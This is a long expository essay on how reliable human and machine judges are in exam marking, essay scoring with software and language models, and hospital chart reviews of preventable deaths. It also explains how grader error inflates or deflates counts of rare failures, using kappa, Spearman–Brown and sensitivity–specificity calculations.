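Suppose marking errors have a standard deviation of four marks and each grade covers ten marks. A student in the middle of a grade receives the definitive grade about 79% of the time, but a student on a boundary receives it only about half the time. If students are spread evenly across the grade, the average is 68%. Averaging the marks of two independent markers would raise this to about 77%. Widening the grades to 20 marks, with a single marker, would raise it to 84%, so the probability of receiving the definitive grade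 depends on the design of the examination as well as on its markers.

For whole qualifications in 2017, the probability of receiving the definitive grade ranged from 0.96 for one mathematics qualification to 0.52 for one in English language and literature. Ofqual's first report, in 2016, showed a similar pattern for individual papers. The average was about 95% for French and 85% for physics, but just over 50% for English literature, according to Tes' *Markers disagree with ‘correct’ grades on half of English literature exam papers*. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because combining several papers makes the overall grade more consistent.

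These figures are old, but there seem to be no newer ones by subject. Dennis Sherwood, a critic of grading in England, says Ofqual has published reliability figures for whole subjects only once, in November 2018, for 14 subjects. According to a 2017 paper for Ofqual's board, quoted by FE News, Ofqual could by then produce such figures routinely.

HEPI's *1 school exam grade in 4 is wrong. Does this matter?* argues that a grade is wrong if it differs from the one a senior examiner's marks would have produced. Rhead and colleagues reply that more than one mark can be legitimate for an essay, while the boards' systems record only one. Ofqual also stresses, as Tes reports, that the probability of coming within one grade of the definitive grade was above 0.95 for every qualification. Coming within one grade is another version of adjacent agreement, and it doesn't help a student who needs a particular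 grade for a college place.

Two competent examiners can reasonably give the same essay different marks without either being wrong. But the grade is unreliable if it depends on which of them marks the essay, and the student may have no remedy. According to Ofqual (2019), boards reviewing a grade should correct errors but should not replace one legitimate mark with another. In summer 2025, reviewers found errors in 198,880 of the 513,045 components they checked (38.8%), according to Tes' *How many exam grades contain marking errors?*. Schools usually request reviews of marks they already doubt, so this rate can't be applied to all scripts.

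Ofqual's probabilities are also not comparable with the agreement between two NeurIPS committees, because Ofqual compared an ordinary examiner with a senior one, whose marks are presumably more consistent. In the example above, if the definitive marks contain no error, two ordinary examiners would give the same grade only about 57% of the time, while one examiner would match the definitive grade 68% of the time.

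The estimates could overstate agreement, because examiners who remember a seed will match its mark too easily and because the model assumes that errors on different questions are unrelated. They could also understate it, because senior examiners may have chosen unusually difficult answers as seeds. Rhead and colleagues warn that a board could easily improve its figures by using only easy seeds, which would make the monitoring less useful without improving the marking.

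### Comparative judgment

In comparative judgment, examiners compare scripts in pairs instead of marking them, and a statistical model combines the comparisons into a scale. The idea is nearly as old as the study by Starch and Elliott. *Notes on the Significance and Use of the Hillegas Scale* describes how the judgments of 160 English teachers in 1912 placed passages by Hawthorne and Thackeray on the same scale as compositions by high school students.

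The usual method today is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each script a value and assumes that the chance of a judge choosing script A over script B depends only on the difference between their values, a and b:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)).

Two scripts of equal value each win half the time. If their values differ by 1, the better script wins 73% of the time, and if they differ by 2, it wins 88%. A computer finds the values that make the judges' actual choices most likely. A script's value therefore rises more when it beats one that often wins than when it beats one that usually loses.

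This removes differences in severity but not in what judges value, so a reliable scale needs many comparisons per script.

Verhavert and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis on the Reliability of Comparative Judgement*, combined 49 assessments to find out how many comparisons are needed for reliable results. They measured reliability as the share of the variance in scripts' estimated values that did not come from estimation error. Reaching 0.70 took 10 to 14 comparisons per script, and reaching 0.90 took 26 to 37. Each comparison covers two scripts, so 100 scripts would need 500 to 700 comparisons to reach 0.70.

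The high reliability of comparative judgment therefore comes largely from the number of times each essay is read. By the Spearman–Brown formula, even Diederich's readers, with no rubric and a reliability of 0.31, would reach 0.70 with about five or six readings per essay and 0.90 with about 20. A comparison contains less information than a grade on a nine-point scale but may be quicker to make, so the better method is the one that gives higher reliability for the same total reading time.

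Some systems try to reduce the number of comparisons needed by pairing scripts that have done about equally well so far, since a judge's choice between an excellent script and a terrible one adds little information. In *Investigating the Reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, Tom Bramley (2015) used simulations to show that this adaptive pairing can inflate the reliability figure. The figure could be substantial even when the simulated judges chose at random.

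Suppose all the scripts are equally good. Some win their first comparisons by luck, and the system then pairs them mainly with other early winners. They win about half of these later comparisons, which seems to confirm that they belong near the top. They rarely meet the early losers, so there is little evidence that the two groups are equal. The estimated values spread out, and the reliability formula counts the spread as real differences in quality. Random pairing avoids this problem. Comparing scales that two separate groups of judges build for the same scripts also provides a check on reliability.

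### Machine scoring

In 2012, more than 655,000 people took the GRE, an admission test for graduate schools that required two essays. Volumes like this encouraged testing companies to develop software that scores essays. Earlier systems measured features such as vocabulary and grammar, and used human-scored essays to set the weight of each feature. The GRE and the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers, both use automated scoring.

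Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, proposed acceptance thresholds that are still common, as Casabianca and colleagues explain:

| Measure | Threshold | Example that fails |
|---|---|---|
| QWK or correlation between machine and human scores | at least 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Drop in agreement compared with two human raters | less than 0.10 | two humans reach 0.85, machine and human reach 0.74 |
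| Difference between average scores, in standard deviations | less than 0.15 | the machine averages 3.4 and humans 3.1, with a standard deviation of 1 |

The threshold is 0.70 because a correlation of that size corresponds to about half of the variance in scores (0.70² = 0.49). Williamson, Xi and Breyer also recommended checking some results separately for different groups of students. They designed the framework mainly for systems that work alongside human markers and suggested that a machine working alone might have to meet stricter standards.

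A system can pass these tests and still perform poorly on others. Casabianca and colleagues mention a question on which a machine had a QWK of 0.86 and almost the same average score as human raters. But they estimated that it predicted the average score many raters would give with only 25% less error than giving every answer the overall mean.

On the picture question, by contrast, the machine removed nearly 99% of that error. Its scores had an estimated correlation of 0.99 with this average of many raters' scores, whereas a single rater with a reliability of 0.82 would reach about 0.91. Software trained on many human scores can therefore predict the raters' average score better than one person can, but it also learns any mistakes the raters share.

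Longer essays are often better, so an automated scoring system that rewards length can come closer to human scores without assessing the argument. Joanna Williamson's *Principles of AI use in marking* describes including such features as a choice for the system's designers, who may gain accuracy from a measure that has little to do with quality. Studies by Perelman and Deane, cited in *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses* (Tang, Ambrose and Cheng, 2026), found that some systems rewarded length or advanced vocabulary regardless of content. Once students know this, they can pad their essays, which weakens the link between length and quality. Research on language models as judges, including automated graders of professional AI work, has also found that they tend to rate longer answers higher.

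Large language models can apply a written rubric without training on scored essays. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4o and four experienced instructors score 20 handwritten answers to a university physics problem. GPT-4o agreed with the instructors about as well as they agreed with one another. Agreement was highest for very good and very poor answers and lower for partly correct ones, which most need careful judgment.

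The instructors' scores were more consistent when they used a detailed checklist than when they used general descriptions of each skill. But they used the checklist second, after more practice, and on a different set of ten answers, so the result is suggestive at best. Tang and colleagues also deliberately included strong, middling and weak answers, and this range may have raised the overall agreement.

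Essay results are mixed too. Tang and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which GPT-4's scores closely matched those of trained raters, and a 2025 study by Bui and Barrot in which ChatGPT did not give the same essays similar scores at two different times. A test of one version is weak evidence about the next, because newer models may behave differently and companies can update models without notice.

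Joanna Williamson concludes that the evidence doesn't support a general case for AI marking in high-stakes qualifications. Ofqual forbids using AI as the only marker, but in January 2026 it described quality assurance and the training of new markers as promising uses (Ofqual, 2026). For example, an AI system could score scripts independently and flag large differences from the human mark for review. This is safer than asking a person to approve the AI's mark, because someone who has already seen a mark may not think carefully about what the script deserves.

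### Whether rubrics buy agreement at the cost of validity

The simplest way to raise agreement is to make markers ignore anything they might disagree about. A rubric could give one point each for a thesis statement, three examples and a conclusion, and two markers would agree almost perfectly. But the rubric would also give a dull essay with all the required parts a higher score than a brilliant one without a formal conclusion. Writing teachers at one American university named 89 criteria that influenced their judgments of students' work, far more than a practical rubric could include.

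Holistic scoring lets raters consider more of these criteria, but it can also lead them to agree for bad reasons. *The Impact of Essay Features on Initial Impressions and Final Assessments* (Gardiner, 2004) describes the objection that raters read too quickly and rely on first impressions. Raters who share a first impression will agree even if it is mistaken.

Defenders of rubrics can reply that unguided marking isn't very valid either. With a reliability of 0.31, one reader's grades can't correlate with anything at more than about 0.56, the square root of 0.31. Published criteria also tell students in advance what examiners will reward, so their results don't depend on guessing whether the marker cares most about ideas or spelling. A board also doesn't have to put agreement above everything else. England still sets English essays despite their low consistency, and Rhead and colleagues advise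 against judging them by the standards of mathematics.

Haswell argues in *Paul B. Diederich?* that the 1961 study needs a new interpretation, because Diederich's unpublished papers show how progressive his approach to writing assessment was. The study's stated purpose was to reveal differences of opinion rather than eliminate them. Diederich and his coauthors hoped that understanding the causes of these differences would bring judges closer together. Both aims are compatible with a rubric that keeps several of the opinions, for example as separate scores for ideas and mechanics.

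Whether a narrow rubric is worth its cost depends partly on the number of readers. Suppose that with a broad rubric one reader has a reliability of 0.31, and that the average of very many readers would correlate at 0.9 with the quality the board wants to measure. With a narrow rubric, one reader has a reliability of 0.80, but the average of very many readers would correlate with that quality at only 0.6. The correlation of actual scores with quality is then this upper limit multiplied by the square root of their reliability:

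| Readers per essay | Broad rubric | Narrow rubric |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.59 |

With one reader, the narrow rubric gives slightly more valid scores because it removes so much noise. With two, the broad rubric is better, and its advantage grows with every additional reader. These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever a narrow rubric leaves out something important. A board that can have each script read only once therefore has a reason to use a narrow rubric. That reason doesn't apply to a research team with several experts to grade every AI-written report.

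## Chart review and judgments of whether care was at fault

A hospital that wants to know whether its care harmed a patient usually asks a clinician to read the patient's chart, which includes notes, test results and medication records. If the reviewer decides that the care caused harm, they also judge whether the harm was preventable. Unlike examination boards, which can reword a question that markers struggle to score consistently, hospitals have to review the cases they have. Chart reviewers also know how each case ended, which can bias their view of earlier decisions.

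An adverse event is harm caused by medical care rather than by the illness, and it need not involve a mistake. *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios* (Hogan, Zipfel and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a patient who has a brain hemorrhage after receiving a clot-dissolving drug for a heart attack. If the drug was the right treatment, the hemorrhage was an adverse event but not an avoidable one.

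### Implicit and explicit review

In implicit review, experts judge a case by their own overall opinion. In explicit review, they check it against a list of criteria fixed in advance, such as whether a patient with pneumonia received antibiotics within a set number of hours. Two reviewers who find the same time for the antibiotics in the chart will give the same answer. But a list can't anticipate every patient for whom the usual treatment would have been wrong.

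Most studies of preventable deaths use a compromise called structured implicit review, which the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed in the 1980s. The reviewer uses a form to work through the hospital stay roughly in order and rate each phase, such as diagnosis or treatment (Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues, *Ranking Hospitals Based on Preventable Hospital Death Rates*, 2019). The reviewer then gives an overall verdict based on professional judgment. Earlier research found unstructured review less reliable, presumably because reviewers go through the record in different ways.

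In a Dutch study of hospital deaths, *Adverse events at the end of life of hospital patients*, reviewers first looked for triggers, which are listed warning signs that harm may have occurred, and then decided whether there had been an adverse event. When one reviewer found a trigger, a second reviewer also found one 97.4% of the time. For adverse events, the figure was 63.0%.

Part of this gap arises because triggers were so common. The percentages imply that about 91% of the records had one. When one reviewer found nothing, the other agreed about equally often in both stages (75.0% and 75.4%). If both reviewers made positive findings at the same rate, kappa was about 0.72 for triggers and 0.38 for adverse events. Reviewers still agreed more on triggers, but a trigger shows only that something may have gone wrong.

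### The Harvard method

The Harvard Medical Practice Study, published in 1991, combined explicit and implicit review in two stages, and many later studies copied this design. The researchers sampled records from 51 hospitals in New York State. Nurses checked the records against a list of screening criteria, such as a transfer to another hospital. Physicians then read the records that met any of the criteria and judged whether care had caused harm and whether negligence was responsible.

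The Doctors Company's *An “Epidemic” of Medical Malpractice?* reports that 7,817 of 31,429 sampled records met the screening criteria and that physicians read 7,743 of these. Screening therefore saved the physicians from reading about three-quarters of the sample. They found 1,278 adverse events and attributed 306 of them to negligence.

The Doctors Company, a malpractice insurer with an interest in the result, objected that an event counted as negligent if two physicians' ratings averaged at least 4 on a six-point scale, or "more likely than not." Ratings of 6 and 2 would have been enough, even though the physicians disagreed. Agreement on negligence was poor, with a kappa of 0.24 when physicians reviewed 318 cases a second time. Averaging two ratings was still better than relying on one, but by the Spearman–Brown formula the average of two such ratings would have a reliability of only about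 0.39.

Screening also keeps physicians from correcting mistakes in the records it filters out. In *Development and evaluation of a German Paediatric Trigger Tool (PAED-TT-GER)*, published in 2026, a second specialist read a child's record only if the first doctor had found a trigger, so high agreement between the two would not show how many adverse events the first doctor had missed.

### Finding harm and judging whether it was preventable

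Klein, Rennenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, tested whether a committee at a Dutch university hospital would repeat its own verdicts. Nurses there screen the records of all patients who die. A specialist in the relevant field studies each record that has a trigger for review and presents it to the committee, which discusses and judges the case. The researchers randomly chose 50 cases from 2013 to 2015 and had the committee judge them again without seeing the earlier results.

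The committee found 25 adverse events the first time and 28 the second time, including 22 that it found both times. It agreed with itself on 82% of the records, for a kappa of 0.64. Its verdicts on whether the events were preventable changed more:

| | Second time: preventable | Second time: not preventable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First time: preventable | 10 | 7 | 17 |
| First time: not preventable | 1 | 5 | 6 |
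| Total | 11 | 12 | 23 |

The committee reversed 7 of its 17 verdicts that an event had been preventable. Kappa for preventability was 0.32, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.65. (Klein and colleagues' table for this comparison has 23 events, although they count 22 as found both times.) In the 19 cases that a different specialist presented the second time, kappa was 0.66 for finding an adverse event but 0.03 for preventability. With so few cases, the true value for preventability could be as high as 0.55.

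The committee also judged whether each event might have contributed to the patient's death, and gave the same answer both times for 21 of 22 events. But it answered yes for all 22 the second time, so the 95% agreement is exactly what chance would produce.

Two separate committees would probably agree less than this one did with itself, since its membership was stable and members may have remembered some cases. Other studies found the same difference between the two questions. Three independent reviews of 500 records from Utah and Colorado produced kappas of about 0.4 for adverse events and 0.2 for negligent ones. In *Peer review of the quality of care*, five ratings of patients' outcomes had reliabilities above 0.40, but no rating of how clinicians had managed the patients did, partly because reviewers could not tell well-managed cases from poorly managed ones.

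Preventability is harder to judge because the record shows only what happened. The reviewer has to imagine different care and estimate how the patient would have responded. Studies also define the term differently. Klein and colleagues call an event preventable if, in retrospect, certain measures could have prevented it. In the Dutch study of end-of-life care, the care must also have fallen below the expected standard. If a patient has an allergic reaction to a drug they have never taken before, withholding the drug would have prevented it, but the doctor who prescribed it may have done nothing wrong.

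Klein and colleagues blame the low agreement on the lack of a clear definition. A shared definition would make studies easier to compare, but it might not make reviewers agree much more. *Methods for evaluating adverse drug event preventability in emergency department patients* compared three instruments, one based on best practice, one on error and one on an algorithm. With each instrument, agreement between clinicians had a kappa of 0.53 to 0.55. The three instruments produced nearly the same verdicts, with kappas of 0.88 to 0.99, so most of the disagreement came from the clinicians. These clinicians agreed more than Klein's committee agreed with itself, perhaps because any written method helps or because harm from drugs is easier to judge.

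*Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)*, a reporting standard published in 2026, asks researchers to describe their preventability scale and give the exact wording of its ratings. Without the exact wording, readers can't tell whether "possibly preventable" in one study means the same as "potentially preventable" in another.

### The reliability of a single review

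The 2019 review by Manaseki-Holland and colleagues covers 23 studies from 1985 to 2017.

| Question | Studies reporting reliability | Range for one review | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the death preventable? | 9 | 0.10–0.50 | 0.33 |
| Was the adverse event preventable? | 8 | 0.21–0.76 | 0.36 |

The medians are close to the 0.29 estimated for a conference review and the 0.31 that Diederich and colleagues found for essay readers who had no common criteria. The extremes are less informative, and the lowest figure, 0.10, comes from only 15 cases.

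Manaseki-Holland and colleagues calculate that if a single review has a reliability of 0.35, a hospital would need six reviews of a record to reach 0.75, eight to reach 0.8, and 17 to reach 0.9, a level often recommended for high-stakes decisions. They found no data on whether reviewers' training or experience affects agreement. In the studies that described training in enough detail, it introduced reviewers to the form and to difficult cases but did not define preventability.

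Range restriction probably lowers some of these figures, because reviewers consider few deaths preventable. In the Canadian study *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital*, four physicians rated each of 480 deaths from 0 to 100, and 80% of the ratings were zero. The study reports a reliability of 0.14 for one reviewer and 0.68 for the mean of four. These two values are inconsistent, because under the Spearman–Brown formula a reliability of 0.14 for one reviewer gives only 0.39 for the mean of four. A mean reliability of 0.68 would imply about 0.35 for one reviewer, which is closer to the other studies.

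Reviewers might also disagree because a scale with only a few categories forces them to round their opinions. Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals*, using reviews of 191 deaths by 22 doctors in Britain and 111 deaths by 13 doctors in the United States. Reviewers rated each death on a five-point scale from "definitely" to "definitely not" preventable, and also estimated preventability from 0 to 100%.

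| Reviews | Scale | Variance from the case | From the reviewer's severity | Remaining variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British | Five-point | 27% | 14% | 58% |
| British | 0–100% | 27% | 9% | 64% |
| American | Five-point | 23% | 17% | 60% |
| American | 0–100% | 22% | 7% | 71% |

The reliability of a single review is the share of the variance due to the case. It was almost the same on both scales, so letting reviewers score more precisely did not make them more consistent. Most of the error was in the remaining variance, which combines pattern and occasion noise. Removing differences in severity between reviewers would raise the reliability of the British five-point ratings only from 0.27 to about 0.32.

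Manaseki-Holland and colleagues argue that nobody has shown these estimates match the true probability of preventing a death. They suggest asking reviewers how good the care was and using the answers to compare hospitals or follow changes over time. Hayward and Hofer found in 2001 that noise also inflates counts of preventable deaths.

### Several remedies at once

Hogan and colleagues tried to make chart review as reliable as practical in a study of 3,400 deaths at 34 English hospital trusts (organizations that run one or more hospitals). They recruited 67 experienced doctors and gave them a day of training, written guidance and a structured form. Reviewers could ask the lead researcher or a more experienced reviewer for help, and they discussed with an expert every death that seemed at all avoidable.

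Two doctors reviewed a random sample of 486 deaths. Their agreement on whether a death was more likely than not avoidable had a kappa of 0.45 (95% interval 0.24 to 0.66), which is moderate but better than most of the estimates in the 2019 review. Hogan and colleagues had no comparison group, so the study can't show which measures helped or how much. If the second reviews included verdicts reached after discussion with an expert, advice from the same expert could also have raised agreement.

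Reviewers judged 3.6% of all deaths avoidable. If each doctor in the double reviews gave that verdict at the same 3.6% rate, a kappa of 0.45 means that the two agreed on about 96% of deaths, but that when one called a death avoidable, the other agreed only about 47% of the time. A family or a surgeon could therefore get the opposite verdict from a different reviewer.

Hogan and colleagues say that high reliability would take five or more reviewers per record, which was not feasible. The Spearman–Brown formula supports this. If a single reviewer's ratings have a reliability of 0.45, the mean of five reviewers' ratings has a reliability of 0.80.

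### Discussion between reviewers

Having reviewers talk to each other seems like a cheaper remedy, since one may point out a test result that the other overlooked. Researchers tested this in a study published in 2000. Thirteen physicians completed 741 reviews of 95 hospital records, all from patients with a serious laboratory abnormality, such as kidney failure. The physicians rated each record alone, then discussed it in pairs and rated it again.

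| Question | Comparison | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did care cause the abnormality? | Within a pair | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| | Across pairs | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| How good was the care overall? | Within a pair | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| | Across pairs | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Discussion made paired physicians agree much more with each other, but hardly more with physicians in other pairs. Grant panels show the same pattern. If the discussions had mainly corrected factual oversights, every pair should have moved toward the same answer.

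The table also shows that before discussion, physicians from different pairs agreed less about the quality of care than about whether care had caused the problem. Reviewers who rate quality don't have to make an uncertain estimate of what would have happened with different care, but their ratings may not be more reliable than judgments about cause.

Contact between reviewers makes other agreement figures harder to interpret. *Validating adverse events in administrative healthcare data in Ireland* reports agreement of at least 90% and substantial kappas between reviewers who followed a detailed protocol. The reviewers worked side by side and could discuss questions about the charts, which the paper lists as a strength. This may have improved the data, but it also means the reviews were not fully independent.

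### Why a second reviewer did not help

The Dutch Adverse Event Study assigned two physicians to each of 4,272 records in the hope of getting more reliable results. They reviewed each record independently and discussed any disagreement until they reached a consensus. For *The inter-rater agreement of retrospective assessments of adverse events does not improve* (2009), Zegers, de Bruijne and colleagues had second pairs of physicians review 119 of the records. Kappa for whether an adverse event had occurred was 0.64 within pairs but only 0.25 between pairs. They concluded that two physicians with a consensus procedure were no more reliable than one.

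This does not contradict the Spearman–Brown formula, which describes the average of independent scores, because these pairs did not average anything. The second opinion could change the verdict only when the two physicians disagreed, and then they had to settle on yes or no. If the more persuasive physician usually won, whether right or wrong, the verdict was in effect one person's opinion, and two pairs would agree about as often as two single physicians.

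Averaging the physicians' ratings would have reflected their disagreement. Suppose two physicians rate one event 6 and 2 on a six-point scale, and both rate another event 6. The averages are 4 and 6, so the first event correctly gets a lower score, as the less certain one, whereas a consensus procedure could record both events as a yes.

The formula also requires the physicians' errors to be independent. With a single-reviewer reliability of 0.64, it predicts a reliability of 0.78 for the mean of two reviewers' ratings, far above the agreement between pairs. The gap probably arose because members of a pair had come to judge cases in similar ways. Signs of this appeared in the 2000 study even before partners discussed a record.

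The Dutch result is also less certain than the paper's title suggests. The 95% interval for agreement between pairs ran from 0.05 to 0.45. If a single physician's reliability was 0.25, the formula predicts 0.40 for the mean of two. That is inside the interval, so the study could not rule out a normal gain from a second reviewer. *Combining ratings from multiple physician reviewers helped to overcome the uncertainty* (Forster, O'Rourke and Shojania, 2007) reported better results from combining ratings statistically.

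### Knowing the outcome

Even reviewers who agree can share a bias, and one source of bias in chart review is knowing what happened to the patient. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 anesthesiologists to judge the care in 21 cases in which anesthesia had gone wrong. The researchers wrote a second version of each case that changed only the outcome, from recovery to permanent injury or the reverse. They randomly divided the two versions among the sets of cases given to reviewers.

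Reviewers were about 30% more likely to judge care substandard when the outcome was severe. The care was the same in both versions of a case, so the severity of the outcome must have changed their judgment. An anesthesiologist can't know in advance how a patient will fare, so the outcome should not affect whether reviewers think a decision was reasonable at the time.

Reliability studies can't detect this bias. It could even increase agreement, because all the reviewers are responding to the same irrelevant fact.

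The size of this hindsight effect probably depends on the question. In a survey about malpractice cases, changing the patient's outcome had little effect on whether primary care physicians thought the patient should have seen a specialist, while changing the symptoms had a large effect. A specific question about referral may leave less room for hindsight than a general verdict on the care.

None of the studies in the 2019 review hid the outcome from reviewers, which is hard to do when every patient in a sample has died. A hospital could mix in records of similar patients who survived and remove everything written after the decision in question. It could also measure the bias in its own process by showing some reviewers a different outcome, as the 1991 experiment did. The same precautions apply when doctors grade a chatbot's medical advice after learning what happened to the patient.

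### Chart review with language models

Language models can read charts much faster than clinicians, and researchers are testing them on parts of the task. The 2026 paper *Extracting adverse event nature, severity, timelines and resulting interventions from clinical notes* used a model to find adverse events in the notes of patients receiving CAR-T therapy, a cancer treatment that uses modified immune cells. Two people checked the model's output. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.86 on whether the patient had cytokine release syndrome, a well-known complication, and 0.96 on its grade. It was only 0.40 on the nature of adverse events from a broader list fixed in advance, so the model's measured accuracy on that list depended partly on who checked it.

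Other projects also focus on finding events or their causes. *Utilizing large language models for detecting hospital-acquired conditions* (2025) tests whether a model can detect blood clots in the lungs, using charts that six nurses reviewed under a fixed protocol. *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies whether models can judge how likely it is that a drug caused a reported reaction. Neither task requires the model to decide whether better care would have prevented the harm.

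Testing a model on preventability would be harder because reviewers' judgments are unreliable. If a single review has a reliability of 0.35, even a model that judged preventability perfectly could correlate with one reviewer's ratings at no more than about 0.59. Comparing the model with the mean of eight independent reviews would raise that limit to about 0.90. A hospital that compared a model with only one physician could therefore mistake the physician's errors for the model's.

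## How grader error distorts counts of rare failures

When failures are rare, chart reviewers' false alarms often outnumber the failures they miss, because reviewers read far more sound cases than real failures and could raise a false alarm on any of them. The two kinds of error then don't cancel out in the total, and the count comes out too high. This problem was part of a public dispute in 2001 over how many patients die from medical errors in American hospitals.

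### The dispute over deaths from medical error

In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, estimated in its report *To Err Is Human* that medical errors killed 44,000 to 98,000 hospital patients a year. It extrapolated from two chart-review studies, the Harvard study in New York and a later one in Utah and Colorado. *How many deaths are due to medical error?*, a check of the institute's sources, found that the two studies had not formally assessed how reliable their judgments about preventability were.

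In *Errors in the report on medical errors?* (2001), Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer of the US Department of Veterans Affairs analyzed 383 reviews by 14 internists of 111 deaths at seven of the department's hospitals. The internists rated 22.7% of the deaths as at least possibly preventable and 6% as probably or definitely preventable. They also estimated that 6% of the patients would have left the hospital alive with the best care. That estimate fell to 0.5% of the deaths, or about one patient per 10,000 admissions, after Hayward and Hofer adjusted for the variability and skewness of the ratings and counted only patients who would have lived at least three more months in good cognitive health.

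The reviewers did not agree well. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues later analyzed ratings of what appear to be the same 111 deaths and found a reliability of only 0.23 for a single review on the five-point scale. California Healthline's *JAMA Study Refutes IOM Report Estimates of Medical Errors* reports that in almost every case where one doctor blamed an error for the death, most of the others disagreed.

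The drop from 6% to 0.5% doesn't show how much reviewer error had inflated earlier counts, because it combines a correction for that error with a change in the question. A dying patient who would have lived six more weeks without a drug error could count toward the first figure but not the second. News reports nevertheless turned the result into a new national total of 5,000 to 15,000 deaths.

Lucian Leape, who coauthored the institute's report and had worked on the Harvard study, objected to the change in the question (*How Many Medical Error Deaths Are There Really?*, 2001). He argued that it is unethical to treat an error as less important because the patient was dying anyway, and that the reason to study errors is to protect later patients, however long this patient would have lived.

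Leape also criticized the methods because the patients were elderly veterans and only 62 of the 111 deaths had more than one review. He said the 0.5% rested on just seven patients (about 6% of 111). That may misdescribe how the 0.5% was calculated, because an average of reviewers' estimates can include small chances of survival for many more patients. But 0.5% of 111 deaths is only about half a patient, which is a weak basis for a national total.

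Leape noted that the uncorrected 6% was close to the 8% found in the Harvard study, and he took this as confirmation. But if reviewers in both studies raised false alarms at similar rates, the two figures would agree and both be too high.

In Patient Safety Alert's *New report confirms quality problems are extensive* (2001), Hayward said that hospitals had serious quality problems and that a patient's short life expectancy was no reason to dismiss an error. But he also said that many of the "errors" were differences of opinion about difficult decisions in very sick patients. Leape's argument about prevention doesn't answer this point, because a hospital that wants to prevent errors still needs to know which flagged cases contain one. Otherwise it may change care that was not at fault.

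### How false alarms inflate a count

The size of the distortion depends on three numbers. The first is p, the true share of cases that are failures. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that a reviewer flags, and specificity is the share of sound cases that the reviewer correctly leaves alone. Flags come from two sources. Real failures contribute p × sensitivity, and false alarms contribute (1 − p) × (1 − specificity), so

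apparent rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity).

Suppose 3% of 10,000 records contain a preventable death, and a reviewer has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 95%:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventable | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| Not preventable | 485 | 9,215 | 9,700 |
| Total | 665 | 9,335 | 10,000 |

The apparent rate is about 6.7%, more than twice the true rate, and only 180 of the 665 flags (27%) are correct, even though the reviewer judged 94% of the records correctly. A second reviewer with the same error rates, working independently, would also report about 6.7% and would agree with the first on 89% of records. As with the ethics flags at NeurIPS, matching totals don't show that the reviewers found the same cases or that the totals are right.

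The same errors hide improvement. Suppose doctors with these error rates check a chatbot's answers for dangerous advice, and a new version cuts the true rate from 2% to 1%. The share of answers they flag falls only from 6.1% to 5.6%, because about four in five of the original flags were false alarms.

More sensitive reviewers don't solve this problem. Forster and colleagues estimated in 2007 that physicians looking for adverse events had a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 94%. If 3% of cases were adverse events, only 31% of a single physician's flags would be correct. When failures are rare, a small gain in specificity removes more false flags than a large gain in sensitivity adds correct ones.

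### When errors cancel or produce an undercount

Grader error inflates a count only if false alarms outnumber misses:

(1 − p) × (1 − specificity) > p × (1 − sensitivity).

The two sides are equal when

p = (1 − specificity) / [(1 − specificity) + (1 − sensitivity)].

The reviewer in the example counts the right number of failures when the true failure rate is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.40), or about 11%, although about 40% of the flags are wrong at that rate. The reviewer counts too many failures when the true rate is lower and too few when it is higher.

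In an earlier exchange about the Harvard study, Leape suggested that reviewers' errors in the two directions may have canceled out, but accepted that nobody knew. By the formula, at a true rate of 3% and a sensitivity of 60%, the errors cancel only if specificity is about 98.8%. A reviewer who is slow to blame colleagues might reach that level, and one who is even slower would undercount preventable deaths.

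As a rule of thumb, Hayward, Heisler and colleagues (2007) say that unreliable ratings generally lead to substantial overestimates when the true rate is below 20%. The warning is reasonable for preventable deaths. Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues (2019) report that most studies since 2008 put these at 3% to 6% of hospital deaths. But a low true rate doesn't by itself lead to an overestimate, because the effect of rating errors also depends on how cautious the reviewers are.

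A study of more common events found the opposite distortion, an undercount. In *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating* (2012), Forster, Taljaard and colleagues had 30 physicians rate 319 reports of patients who had done badly after leaving the hospital. The physicians blamed medical care in 39.7% of their ratings, but a statistical model estimated the true share at 47.6%. The model's estimates of sensitivity (64%) and specificity (83%) give a balance point of 32%. The true share is above that, so the formula predicts an undercount. Estimated sensitivities for individual physicians ranged from 6% to 93%.

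### Estimating error rates without an answer key

Measuring sensitivity directly would require knowing which deaths were preventable. Latent class analysis, which Forster and colleagues used, estimates it from the pattern of the reviewers' verdicts. Walter and Irwig explain that such models treat the true classification of each case as unknown. The analyst assumes that every case belongs to one of two hidden groups and that reviewers flag cases in one group more often than in the other. Software then finds the group sizes and flagging rates that make the observed verdicts most likely.

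Suppose three reviewers with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 95% read the 10,000 records from the earlier example. All three would flag about 66 of the same records. If each had placed the same number of flags at random, all three would have flagged only about three of the same records. The excess suggests that reviewers tend to recognize a small group of records. The size of that group and the two error rates can be calculated from the numbers of records with one, two and three flags. Two reviewers would not be enough, because their verdicts give only two independent counts and there are three unknowns.

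Once the analyst has the error rates, rearranging the formula gives a corrected rate:

p = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

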